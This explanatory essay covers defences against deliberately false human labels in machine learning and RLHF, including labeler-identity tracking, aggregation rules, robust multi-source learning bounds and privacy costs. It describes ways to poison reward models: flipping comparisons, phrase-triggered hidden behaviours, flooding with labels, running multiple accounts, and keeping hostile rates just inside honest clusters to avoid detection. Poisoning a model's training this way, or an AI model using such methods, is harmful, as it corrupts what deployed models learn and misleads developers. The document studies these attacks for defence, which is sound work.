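# Keeping track of which labeler gave which label, as a defence against hostile human feedback

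## The argument for tracking labelers, and what it leaves open

Much of machine learning depends on human judgments. A person records what a photograph shows, or which of two chatbot answers is better, and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs agree with the records. Each judgment is a label, and a labeler is any person or account that supplies labels. Large projects need many labelers. ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, holds roughly 14 million labels from about 25,000 people on an online marketplace for small tasks, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024). Projects that improve OpenAI's models can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

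When many people label data, some may give false labels on purpose. One defence is to store a labeler identity with every label. This is a stable identifier that need not reveal the labeler's real name. The developer then estimates each labeler's way of judging separately and combines the estimates. Glenn Dawson and Robi Polikar of Rowan University argued for this approach in 2021, but their argument supports a weaker conclusion than it first appears to.

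### How labels train a model

A class label puts an item into one of several categories, for example by marking an image as a 7 or a message as spam. A training program, or learner, uses many such labels to fit a classifier, which outputs a probability for each category. A pairwise comparison records which of two outputs a labeler prefers. Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons, mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against the reward model.

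A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same.

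Wang, Wu and colleagues write out the fitting step in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Training minimises the average of −log P over the recorded choices, which makes those choices as probable as possible. Each record raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, and the change is larger the less probable the choice was under the current scores. If A's score is three points above B's, a record preferring B changes the scores about twenty times as much as a record preferring A. This is sensible if the surprising record is honest, because it adds information, but it also gives a false label the most force where the true labels agree. In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from where it began.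 Errors in the reward model therefore become part of what the language model is trained towards.

The formula does not depend on who made the comparison. Casper and colleagues' basic notation treats all the feedback as coming from one human with one reward function, and they warn that this fails to match reality in several ways.

### Who gives false labels, and why

Most bad labels have innocent causes. People get tired, lose interest or run short of time, and payment per example encourages them to rush, as Casper and colleagues point out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds differences in culture, expertise and instructions, and labelers whose standards drift over months. It also notes that some tasks have no single correct preference, since one reader may want a detailed answer that another finds wordy.

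A hostile labeler is someone who gives false labels on purpose to change what the model learns. There is little direct evidence of such people. One anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst response to sabotage the training and sometimes chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That guess is reasonable if a labeler supplies a few labels in a thousand, but not if they supply half of them.

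Labelers could have other motives, though these are harder to document. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers labelers who misreport their preferences so that an otherwise working model favours their own views. An attacker might instead prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, which could plant a hidden behaviour that ordinary use never triggers. Casper and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but thought it unclear whether it was feasible. Wang and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can push a model towards a chosen behaviour just by reversing comparisons, without changing the texts. Hostility to AI itself is another motive. In January 2026 Futurism described Poison Fountain, a project to feed damaging text to AI companies' web crawlers. Its members reportedly work for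 major American AI companies. The project targets web data rather than labels, but people with the same aim could do paid labeling.

### The argument in the appendix

*Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) deals with class labels. In its setting, each item has one label from one labeler, and every labeler receives a random batch of items from the same source. The argument for keeping labeler identities is in Appendix A.2.

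The argument begins with an ideal mapping, which gives every possible item its correct label. Each labeler instead has their own labeler mapping, a rule (possibly random) for turning items into labels. Labelers learned their rules from different experience, so their mappings differ from the ideal and from one another.

Now suppose the developer pools the labels, merging them into one dataset and discarding who gave them. The labels in the pool come from a mixture of the mappings. The appendix makes this point in words, but the formula is simple. If labeler j supplied a share w_j of the labels, and P_j(k | x) is the probability that labeler j gives label k to item x, then the probability of finding label k on item x in the pool is

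P(k | x) = w_1 P_1(k | x) + w_2 P_2(k | x) + … + w_J P_J(k | x),

where J is the number of labelers. A learner that has only the pool has only this mixture to fit, and so it learns the mixture. If some of the labelers are hostile, the mixture may lie a long way from the ideal mapping.

In an invented example, nine honest labelers give 1,000 labels each and are right 90% of the time. A tenth labeler always gives a false label, and it is the same one for every item of the same kind. If the tenth also gives 1,000 labels, the right label has a probability of 81% in the pooled labels and the false one at least 10%, so a classifier that outputs the most probable label still gets the item right. If the tenth gives 9,000 labels, half the total, the right label falls to 45% and the false one rises to at least 50%. The classifier then outputs the false label because it has fitted its data correctly.

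If the learner knows who gave each label, it can fit a separate model to each person's labels, called a per-labeler estimate. The estimates for the nine honest labelers are then the same whether the tenth person gives a thousand false labels or a million, because the other nine models aren't fitted to that person's labels. This property is containment, meaning that a hostile labeler's labels distort only the estimate of that labeler. Dawson and Polikar conclude that the damage stays within the learner's estimate of the hostile labeler's mapping, "thus minimizing the adversary's potential impact."

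This argument is a remark in an appendix, not a theorem, and the paper's checklist marks assumptions and proofs for theoretical results as not applicable. The part before "thus" hardly needs a proof, since containment follows from how the learner divides the data. The word "thus" then introduces a claim about impact, presumably on the model the developer ends up with, but none of the earlier steps concern that model. The paper's experiments on images of digits are relevant to this claim, but only for one way of combining the estimates at a time and one kind of hostile labeler.

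### Two attacks and a model of the attacker

Dawson and Polikar define two attacks. In the first, data flooding, one hostile labeler supplies an overwhelming number of labels compared with the honest labelers, as the tenth labeler above did with 9,000. In the second, several hostile labelers join the project, and none of them needs to supply an unusual number.

When labels are pooled, the two attacks have much the same effect, because each raises the hostile share of the mixture. If the learner instead separates the labelers, flooding by one labeler spoils only one estimate out of ten, however many labels that labeler submits, while four hostile labelers spoil four. Whatever the developer does next must cope with those four bad estimates. According to the paper, its method fails when the hostile fraction becomes extreme.

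Dawson and Polikar's hostile labeler works out which label is most likely to be right and then gives the second most likely one. Random labels would be easy to notice and would mostly cancel out. Take a smudged digit that the labeler thinks is a 4 with probability 0.70, a 9 with probability 0.25 and something else with probability 0.05. An honest labeler answers 4, and a hostile one answers 9. An honest person might make the same mistake, and the false label pushes the learner towards the confusion it is already most prone to. But a hostile labeler who wrongly believes the digit is a 9, with 4 in second place, will answer 4 and help the learner. In one simulated run with handwritten digits, Dawson and Polikar counted 1,168 cases in which a hostile labeler would have given the right label by accident.

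Pairwise comparisons have only two possible answers, so a hostile labeler who always gives the second most likely label reverses their honest choice every time. Such a labeler is fairly easy to defend against, because consistently wrong answers are as informative as consistently right ones if the developer knows which kind they are getting. The model doesn't cover a saboteur who lies only when a certain phrase appears, or a partisan who slants some answers.

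### From many estimates to one model

A developer with ten per-labeler estimates has ten models, each of how one person judges. One of them may be worthless, and Dawson and Polikar note that there is no way to know beforehand which one. The developer usually wants one classifier, or one reward model and one chatbot trained on it, so a second step must turn the estimates into a single result. That step brings the hostile labeler's estimate back together with the others.

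The property that matters after this step is bounded damage, a limit on how far one labeler, or a given share of labelers, can move the final model. Containment does not guarantee this limit. Suppose each estimate is a single number, nine of them are 0, and the hostile labeler makes the tenth 1,000. Even with perfect containment, if the developer averages the numbers, the result is 100, and the hostile labeler can make it as large as they like. If the developer takes the median, the result is 0 however large the tenth number is.

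The same thing can happen in RLHF. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, keep track of which party gave which feedback, estimate a reward function for each party, and then choose one policy (a rule for picking outputs) by an explicit measure of collective welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the version that adds up the parties' rewards under the most favourable conditions possible, with unlimited labels from every labeler, so that each estimate matches exactly what that labeler reported. Their smallest example has two labelers and two answers, a and b. Each answer has two features, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Labeler 1 then pretends to dislike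 the second feature and answers comparisons as if the weights were (1, −1).

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sum when both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, false report | 0 | 3/4 |
| Sum with the false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Honest reports lead to a, while the false report leads to b, which raises labeler 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and cuts labeler 2's from 1/2 to 0. The estimate of labeler 2 is exactly right in both cases.

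In a second example from the same paper, the harm is as large as the setting allows. One labeler among any number claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. Adding up the reports then favours an answer that is worth nothing to everyone else and almost nothing to the liar. This result depends on linear rewards, a rule that adds up the reports, and honest labelers whose preferences are so mild that the false report is as strong as all of theirs combined. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the labeler lies to get a better outcome for themselves, not to do harm. But a hostile labeler can submit any report that a selfish one can, and so could do at least as much harm.

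The crux seems to be how much labelers can exaggerate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines a limiting case in which each labeler always makes the same choice on the same comparison, so a false report can change the direction of a preference but not its strength. In that case, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which no labeler gains by misreporting. This removes a selfish labeler's motive to misreport, but it doesn't deter a hostile labeler, who isn't seeking that gain.

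*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) proves a guarantee for the outcome of a closely related defence, which splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives the intuition that each false item can reach only a limited number of classifiers, and so can change only a limited number of votes. The method assigns items to parts by a hash function, a fixed formula that scatters them without regard to their source, so items from a labeler who floods the dataset would land in every part. Splitting by labeler instead would confine them to one part and one vote. If ten per-labeler classifiers then divide seven to three on an item, a single hostile labeler can at most make it six to four, which leaves the answer unchanged. This limit on the damage depends on both training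 the classifiers separately and taking a vote.

It is hard to establish whether developers do any such tracking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that they select, check, remove and combine labelers in very different ways, often without stating their reasons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still describes protection of already collected comparisons against deliberate attack as missing from the literature.

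Confining a hostile labeler's influence to that labeler's own estimate limits the damage to the model only if five conditions hold. Each labeler must give enough labels for a separate estimate to be informative, because a hostile estimate does not stand out among ten poor ones. The estimates must also share little with one another. These two conditions conflict when labels are scarce. Zhong and colleagues let the parties' reward functions share a common structure because each party's data are limited, and they assume that nobody misreports. If somebody does, the false labels affect the shared structure and, through it, every estimate.

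The combining rule must limit how much any one estimate can change the result. A vote or a median does this, but a plain sum does not. Even a good rule needs either an honest majority or some evidence besides the labelers' agreement with each other, such as check items whose right labels the developer already knows. The identities must also correspond to separate people. If one person holds six of the ten accounts, that person gets six votes, and the record lists them as coming from six different labelers.

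## What pooling loses, and what to record instead

All five of those conditions depend on the developer still knowing who gave each label. A developer who has pooled the labels and discarded the labelers' identities cannot recover those identities by analysing the pool. An invented example shows how much else is lost.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a chatbot's longer answer to its shorter one. A hundred labelers each judge 200 randomly drawn pairs of answers. Eighty are honest and prefer the longer answer half the time, while the other twenty are hostile and always choose it. In the pooled labels, the longer answer wins 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60).

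What can the developer infer from 0.60, knowing that at most a fifth of the labelers are hostile? If honest labelers choose the longer answer at rate h and hostile ones at rate a, then 0.8h + 0.2a = 0.60. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, h can be anything from 0.50 to 0.75. Collecting more labels pins down the 0.60 more exactly but leaves this range as wide as before. Its two ends correspond to two different crowds:

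| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among 80 honest labelers | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rate among 20 hostile labelers | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rate in the pooled labels | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No calculation on the pooled labels can tell these crowds apart, but a developer who recorded who gave each label can do so by calculating each labeler's rate. In crowd A, eighty labelers have rates near 0.50 and twenty have rates of 1.00. In crowd B, eighty have rates near 0.75 and twenty have rates of 0. If the hostile labelers are a minority, the larger cluster is the honest one.

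Hostile labelers who know this will try to keep their rates within the honest cluster, but that limits how far they can shift the overall average. An honest labeler with a true rate of 0.50 who gives 200 labels will show an observed rate that differs from 0.50 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035. A rate of 1.00 is about fourteen standard deviations away. If all twenty hostile labelers instead stay one or two standard deviations above 0.50, they will probably escape detection, but they will raise the overall average by only 0.007 to 0.014, or roughly 0.01, compared with 0.10 when nobody checked identities. With a shift of 0.10, a reward model fitted to the pooled labels under the Bradley-Terry formula would score longer answers 0.41 points higher than shorter ones, although honest labelers like both equally. A shift of 0.01 would reduce that gap to 0.04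 points.

This protection needs many labels from each person. If the same 20,000 labels had come from 20,000 people giving one each, every person's rate would be 0 or 1, whether they were honest or hostile. The honest labelers' rates would not form a cluster, so an unusual rate could not identify a hostile labeler.

### What a learner cannot do with a pool

The range from 0.50 to 0.75 is 0.25 wide, which equals 0.2/(1 − 0.2). The same formula appears in a result on learning from corrupted data. Kearns and Li (1993) showed that if an attacker can tamper with each training example with probability α, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α). Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the attacker see the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt, and showed that no algorithm then has more than a one-half chance of getting its error rate below 2α. When α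 is 0.2, these limits are 25% and 40%, and neither falls as the dataset grows.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, describe both results and then ask what changes when the corruption affects whole sources. In their setting, each of several sources supplies m labelled items, and all honest sources draw from the same distribution. An attacker who knows all the data and the learning algorithm can rewrite everything from a fraction α of the sources but cannot change the rest.

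A learner that merges the data before training gains little from the requirement that the attacker leave the honest sources alone. For any such learner, Konstantinov and colleagues prove that there is a problem with a perfect solution, and an attack on it, that together leave the error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1/20. At α = 0.2 this bound is about 3%, and more data does not lower it. Even with the attacker restricted in this way, the learner is limited because it doesn't know which labels came from the same source.

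The theorem's attacker can also invent the items, which an ordinary hostile labeler cannot. If the developer assigns items at random and honest labelers always agree on the right label, the honest labelers outvote a hostile fifth on every kind of item, even when labels are pooled. Pooling does harm when honest labelers disagree. Suppose a share h of honest labelers prefers one answer and the hostile fifth always backs it. That answer gets a majority of the pooled labels when 0.8h + 0.2 is above 0.5, or when h is above 0.375. The hostile labelers therefore reverse every comparison in which honest support for their side is between 37.5% and 50%. Comparisons between two decent chatbot answers may often be that close.

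### A filter that compares labelers

Konstantinov and colleagues show that a learner that tracks which source gave each label can approach the best achievable error as the number of labels per source grows, if fewer than half of the sources are hostile. Their proof gives an explicit method for doing this.

The filter first measures the distance between each pair of labelers. This distance, which Konstantinov and colleagues call the discrepancy, is the largest gap between a classifier's error rates on the two labelers' data, across all classifiers the learner could choose. The filter then keeps each labeler who is within a set threshold of at least half of the other labelers. The learner merges the data from the remaining labelers and trains on it in the ordinary way. No two labelers need to have judged the same item.

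Honest labelers all pass this test because they draw from the same distribution, so their data is close together once each has given enough labels. A hostile labeler who passes cannot mislead training by much. Hostile labelers are fewer than half, so anyone whose data is close to that of half the others must be close to at least one honest labeler.

Five labelers from the chatbot example have observed rates of 0.47, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 1.00. If the only classifiers available are "always the longer answer" and "always the shorter answer", the discrepancy between two labelers is the difference between their rates. Chance alone gives the difference between two honest labelers a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.10 is a reasonable threshold. The first four labelers pass, the fifth is not within 0.10 of anyone, and the average of the trusted rates is 0.51. If the fifth labeler, who is hostile,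 reports 0.61 instead, that rate is within 0.10 of 0.52 and 0.54, which are half of the other rates. The fifth labeler then passes and raises the average to 0.53, but has to give up most of the distortion to do so.

If a hostile labeler passes the filter, their labels go into the same training set as everyone else's and affect the shared classifier, so the damage is not contained. The filter still bounds that damage without fitting a separate model to each labeler, so a developer who has stored identities can get some protection even if per-labeler estimates prove impractical.

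Measuring these distances takes a lot of computation, though. Ten thousand labelers form about fifty million pairs, and each distance requires a search over all the classifiers the learner could choose. Nobody can do that search exactly for a large neural network. Konstantinov and colleagues describe their work as purely statistical and do not consider how much computation it needs.

### More labelers, or more labels from each

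For many common kinds of model, the error of this method above the best achievable falls roughly as

1/√(km) + α/√m,

where k is the number of honest labelers, m is the number of labels from each, and α is the hostile share. The first term is the usual error from having only km honest labels. The second is the price of not knowing who is honest, and the number of labelers does not appear in it. The table shows the two terms when a fifth of the labelers are hostile.

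| Labelers | Labels from each | 1/√(km) | α/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.0079 | 0.0141 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0141 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |

The last two rows both use two million labels. Recruiting more labelers leaves the hostile term unchanged, but collecting more labels from the same labelers cuts it to a tenth.

The figures show only proportions because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter a good deal. In the full bound, with 100 labelers, 200 labels from each and 95% confidence, the hostile part alone exceeds 0.5, the error rate of random guessing between two categories. With 20,000 labels from each, it is about 0.05. The theorem is therefore a good guide to spending a budget, but it guarantees nothing at the scale of the chatbot example, although the method may still do well there.

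The filter doesn't need α as an input, and when every source is honest it learns about as fast as ordinary training on all the data. It also has a lower error than relying on one trusted labeler, which would give an error of order 1/√m, or 0.07 with 200 labels, compared with 0.022 for the hundred labelers in the first row. These rates assume that the attacker controls a fixed set of accounts. If the attacker can inspect everybody's data before choosing which accounts to take over, the second term in the proven rate becomes the fourth root of α, divided by √m, which is more than three times as large when α is 0.2. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this increase comes from their method of proof.

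The paper's third theorem shows that, in general, a cleverer method can't make up for short records by using more people. However the learner uses the labelers' identities, there are problems and attacks for which the error exceeds α/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20, no matter how many labelers there are. The exception is when the number of hostile labelers stays fixed as the crowd grows, because α then shrinks.

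When an item is rare, collecting more labels from each labeler can help honest labelers outvote hostile ones, even where adding more labelers would not. Suppose one kind of item turns up once in 700, and eighty honest labelers each label 200 random items. About twenty of them will meet it. If twenty hostile labelers all claim to have met it too, and give it the opposite label, the developer sees about twenty labelers on each side. With a hundred times as many labelers in the same proportions, there are about two thousand on each side. If the original hundred labelers each give ten times as many labels instead, about 75 of the honest ones meet the item and outvote the twenty hostile ones.

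The trick works only if hostile labelers can choose or invent their items, so the developer can defend against it by assigning items at random. Only about five of the twenty hostile labelers would then receive this item, and the honest labels would outnumber theirs twenty to five.

### How close a hostile labeler can stay

Konstantinov and colleagues achieve a hostile term of order α/√m but prove only that α/m is unavoidable. For the simpler task of estimating how often each possible answer occurs, Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, had already shown that α/√m is the true limit. Their example was a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users what people mean by a given typing error. No single user supplies enough data, and some users might collude to embarrass the company.

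In their model, each person supplies a batch of m answers, and a share α of the batches can contain anything. The total error is the sum of the errors in the estimated frequencies of all possible answers. If the honest people all have the same underlying frequencies, no algorithm can get the total error below α/√(2m) with a probability above one half, even with infinitely many batches. With a fifth of the labelers hostile and 200 labels each, this limit is 0.01, or half a percentage point on the rate of choosing the longer answer. The hostile labelers in the chatbot example shifted the average by about twice that, so the developer already got near the limit by looking at individual rates.

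Reaching the limit is harder when there are many possible answers. The running time of Qiao and Valiant's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of answers, and their proof that it works covers only cases where fewer than one batch in 900 is hostile. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a practical replacement that runs in polynomial time and is proven to work for hostile shares of up to 40%. Its error exceeds the limit by a constant factor and a slowly growing one, √log(1/α).

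Their algorithm looks for groups of answers on which the batches disagree more than chance would explain. In the chatbot example, with an average rate of 0.60, honest batches of 200 should have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or 0.0012. With twenty labelers at 1.00, the observed variance is about 0.041, roughly 34 times as large. The algorithm then compares each batch with the median and deletes batches at random, with those furthest from the median most likely to be deleted, until the excess variance is small. Each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a hostile batch.

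The constant in Jain and Orlitsky's guarantee is 100, so it too is of little use for short records. They also tested the method on simulated data. With 1,000 samples per batch, 200 possible answers and 40% of the batches hostile, it did nearly as well as an estimator that was given the list of hostile batches, and far better than pooling. It still gave good estimates when 49% were hostile, and it ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. Hostile batches far from the truth were easy to remove, and those very close to it did little harm. The most harmful were at some distance in between, and Jain and Orlitsky searched for that distance in each experiment and reported the results for it. This is good evidence that the method works for estimating frequencies, but not yet that it works for training a chatbot.

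*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the results from frequencies to classifiers. For two-category problems, the excess error is of order α√(log(1/α)/m), whereas training on the pooled data can leave an excess of order α. The general result shows that a suitable selection of batches can be found, but gives no efficient way to find it. The efficient version covers classifiers that take a single number and output "yes" on a limited set of intervals, which are much simpler than an image classifier or a reward model.

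### When honest labelers differ

Everything so far assumes that honest labelers share one distribution. This requires both that they see the same mix of items and that they judge those items the same way, apart from chance.

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, assumes that honest people all label correctly, but not that they all see the same kind of item. Qiao proves that no method can then guarantee a single classifier that works for all of them, even with only one hostile source and unlimited data. The proof needs only two kinds of item. Suppose 98 labelers judge answers in English and two judge answers in Icelandic. One of the two says that a certain Icelandic answer is acceptable, and the other says that it isn't. One of them is lying, but the other 98 can't help identify which, because they have judged only English answers. Knowing who gave each label doesn't help either.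 Whether the liar is the first labeler or the second, the evidence looks the same, so any method will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases.

Qiao's solution is to give each source its own classifier, accurate on that source's items. Training classifiers separately for n sources takes n times as much data as training one. Qiao's algorithm reduces this factor to the order of αn + ln n, provided that the number of sources is not large compared with the complexity of the classifiers. For 100 sources with 5% hostile (α = 0.05), the factor is about 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants. But the algorithm searches through exponentially many possible groups of honest sources, and Qiao conjectures that no efficient algorithm could reduce the data nearly as much. Personal classifiers suit a speech recogniser that adapts to each user, but they don't help a developer who wants one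 model for everybody. That developer would do better to prevent the problem by mixing the items.

Mixing the items does not remove differences in judgment between labelers. Qiao and Valiant allow for these with a quantity η, the furthest that any honest person's frequencies may lie from the target. The unavoidable error then becomes 2η + α/√(2m), and collecting more labels from each person shrinks only the second term. In the chatbot example, suppose honest labelers' true rates vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, because some people simply like long answers. With 200 labels each, the standard deviation of their observed rates is 0.061 instead of 0.035. With 800 labels each, it is 0.053, and no number of labels can bring it below 0.05. Past a few hundred labels per person, longer records do little to distinguish a hostile labeler from an honest one with different tastes.

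### Treating bad labels as scattered outliers

A developer with no identities can still use methods that look for suspicious labels one at a time. One of these is R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) present in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It gives every comparison i its own correction term, δ_i, inside the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes

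1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + δ_i))).

A positive correction δ_i accounts for a choice that the scores make improbable. Training adds a penalty of λ, between 0 and 1, for each unit of correction, so most corrections stay at zero. For given scores, the best correction is log(1/λ − 1) minus the preferred answer's lead in score, or zero if the result is negative.

This caps the pull of each record. With λ at 0.3, a record that contradicts a three-point lead pulls about six times as hard as one that agrees with it, instead of the usual twenty. That helps against careless clicks. But the cap applies to each label, not to each labeler, so the pulls of 10,000 false labels from one person still add up.

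Bukharin and colleagues' theorem reflects this. Their bound on the squared error of the learned rewards contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the total number of labels. The bound guarantees that the error vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n. Ten thousand bad labels matter less as a dataset grows from a hundred thousand to ten million, but if a fifth of the labelers are hostile, s/n stays at 0.2 however large the dataset becomes. The two crowds at the start prove that R3M fails in such cases, since it would receive the same comparisons from both; the bound alone doesn't prove this. Bukharin and colleagues report that R3M did better than standard training on simulated robots and two text tasks when preferences were distorted by chance, short-sightedness or irrational choice. Those results support R3M against scattered mistakes but don't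 show whether it withstands organised hostility.

More recent work has the same limit. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a system that receives one comparison per round, where an attacker may reverse at most C of the comparisons. They give less weight to comparisons about which the current model is most uncertain, because a false label does the most harm there. Their bound on the total loss from corruption still grows in proportion to C, so if C is a fixed share of the rounds, the bound on the loss per round does not shrink to zero.

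### What to record

The essential thing to record is a labeler identifier that stays the same across sessions and projects. If the labeling software issues a new one for every session of twenty labels, the standard deviation of an honest labeler's rate rises from 0.035 to 0.11, and hostile labelers can deviate three times as far without standing out. The developer should attach the identifier to each label and keep those labels even after computing a majority answer for each item, since the majority answer also pools labels from several people.

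The time of each label is worth recording because a labeler's behaviour can change and an account can pass to someone else. Suppose an account in the chatbot example gives 1,000 honest labels and then chooses the longer answer forty times in a row. Its overall rate of choosing the longer answer is 0.52, which is unremarkable. An honest labeler has less than one chance in a trillion of giving forty such labels in a row, but the developer can see the run only if they know the order of the labels.

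The record should also show whether each item reached the labeler by random draw, by the labeler's own choice, or by routing according to language or skill. Without this, a developer can't tell whether two labelers' labels differ because they judge differently or because they saw different items. The record should include skipped items too, because a labeler who can skip freely can undo random assignment by waiting for the items worth attacking.

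The developer should assign items to labelers at random wherever possible. Where only some people can do the work, as with Icelandic, the developer can randomise within that group and treat it as a separate crowd. That group then needs its own honest majority, so two people are too few. A third Icelandic reader or some check items would help more than another thousand English labels.

The more labels each person gives, the more precisely their labeling habits can be estimated. If a labeler answers yes about half the time, the estimate of that rate has a standard deviation of 0.07 after 50 labels, 0.035 after 200 and 0.018 after 800. Richer models of a labeler need more labels. On a fixed budget, this favours recruiting fewer people and collecting more labels from each, but a very small group is more likely to have a hostile majority. If each recruit has an independent 20% chance of being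 hostile, the majority is hostile almost 6% of the time in a group of five and less than 0.1% of the time in a group of 25. Several dozen labelers with several hundred labels each seems a sensible minimum, though no experiment establishes that figure.

A developer should also set an upper limit on the number of labels that training uses from any one identifier, to prevent flooding. Konstantinov and colleagues assume for simplicity that every source supplies the same number of labels, which already excludes flooding.

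### Datasets with and without identifiers, and the cost in privacy

Public datasets differ in whether they record who gave each label. WebVision contains about 2.4 million images in 1,000 categories, collected from Flickr and Google Images, and uses the search terms as training labels. Its makers paid people to clean the labels of the test images, but Dawson and Polikar report that the record of who labeled which image has been lost. Clothing1M, a collection of a million pictures from shopping websites, took its labels from the surrounding text, so it never had labelers in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent would have been the name of the shop, because a shop that writes false descriptions is also a hostile source. By contrast, MultiPref, a public collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers, kept an identifier for each labeler, so researchers can still test new defences on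 it.

Dawson and Polikar, who used simulated labelers, ask the makers of future datasets to keep a record of which labeler gave each label. Keeping this record has drawbacks, mostly for the labelers.

A pseudonym hides a labeler's name but still links all of that person's answers. If twenty comparisons each divide people evenly and independently of the others, there are about a million equally likely patterns of answers. In a workforce of ten thousand, the chance that anyone else shares a given labeler's pattern is about 1%. Somebody who knows how a colleague answered those twenty questions could find that colleague in a published file and read the other 180 answers, which may be sensitive if the comparisons concern politics, religion or health. The defence relies on a long record from each person to expose hostile labelers, but the same record can identify honest ones. Labelers who know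 they are being scored against the crowd may also start to answer as they think the crowd would, which would spoil the feedback less noticeably.

Developers can reduce the risk without giving up the defence. The identifier should be a random number, not a scrambled email address, because anyone with a list of addresses can scramble them all and look for matches. The developer can keep the key that links identifiers to names or payment details in a separate system with few users. For a public release, the developer can issue fresh identifiers, so that outsiders can't use them to link a labeler across datasets. The developer can also round the times to the day or week. Rounding makes sudden changes harder for outside researchers to spot, but the developer still has the exact times.

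None of these steps makes the data anonymous. Under European Union law, the records generally remain personal data for an organisation that holds the key, so it needs a lawful reason to keep them and a deletion date. A reasonable date is after the developer has finished training and investigating the models that used the labels, because the developer may discover a hostile labeler only when a finished model misbehaves.

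## Fitting a separate model for each labeler

After storing labelers' identities, a developer must fit the per-labeler estimates that the containment argument relies on. The usual way to catch a false label is to compare it with other people's labels for the same item, but in Dawson and Polikar's setting each item has only one label. Their method supplies the missing labels by training one model to imitate each labeler and then using every model to label every item.

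### The three stages

Stage 1 trains a separate model to imitate each labeler. Each model is trained on the items that person labeled, with their labels, and on everyone else's items with the labels removed. This is semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labeled items and many unlabeled ones. The leading methods first train a model on the labeled items, then use it to predict labels for the rest and train on those predictions as if people had supplied them, as Carlini explains in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021). These methods can come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training with a hundredth of the labels. If a labeler is hostile, the model imitating them will also give false labels, and stage 1 does not correct this.

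In stage 2, every model labels every item, and a crowd-labelling method merges the answers for each item into one label. Many such methods assume a particular formula for how people make mistakes. Here the answers come from models imitating the labelers, so they contain both the labelers' mistakes and the models' own, and the formula may not fit. Dawson and Polikar therefore recommend methods that need no such formula, such as a weighted majority vote. They used their own method from *OpinionRank* (2021), which weights label sources by a ranking computed on a graph.

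Stage 3 trains the final classifier on the merged labels. Merging should have removed most of the hostile labels, but some labels will still be wrong on items that honest people find hard, so this stage uses a training method that tolerates ordinary errors.

### The experiments

Dawson and Polikar tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their labelers were neural networks, ten for MNIST trained on 200 images each and five for SVHN trained on 20,000 images each. An honest network gave its most confident answer, which was wrong about 7.6% of the time on MNIST and 9% on SVHN. A hostile network gave its second most confident answer.

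| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding: honest labelers | 9, with 1,000 labels each | 4, with 20,000 labels each |
| Flooding: one hostile labeler | 0 to 49,000 labels | 0 to 424,000 labels |
| Several hostile: labels from each labeler | 5,800 | 100,000 |
| Several hostile: number hostile | 0 to 9 of 10 | 0 to 4 of 5 |
| Repetitions | 10 | 5 |

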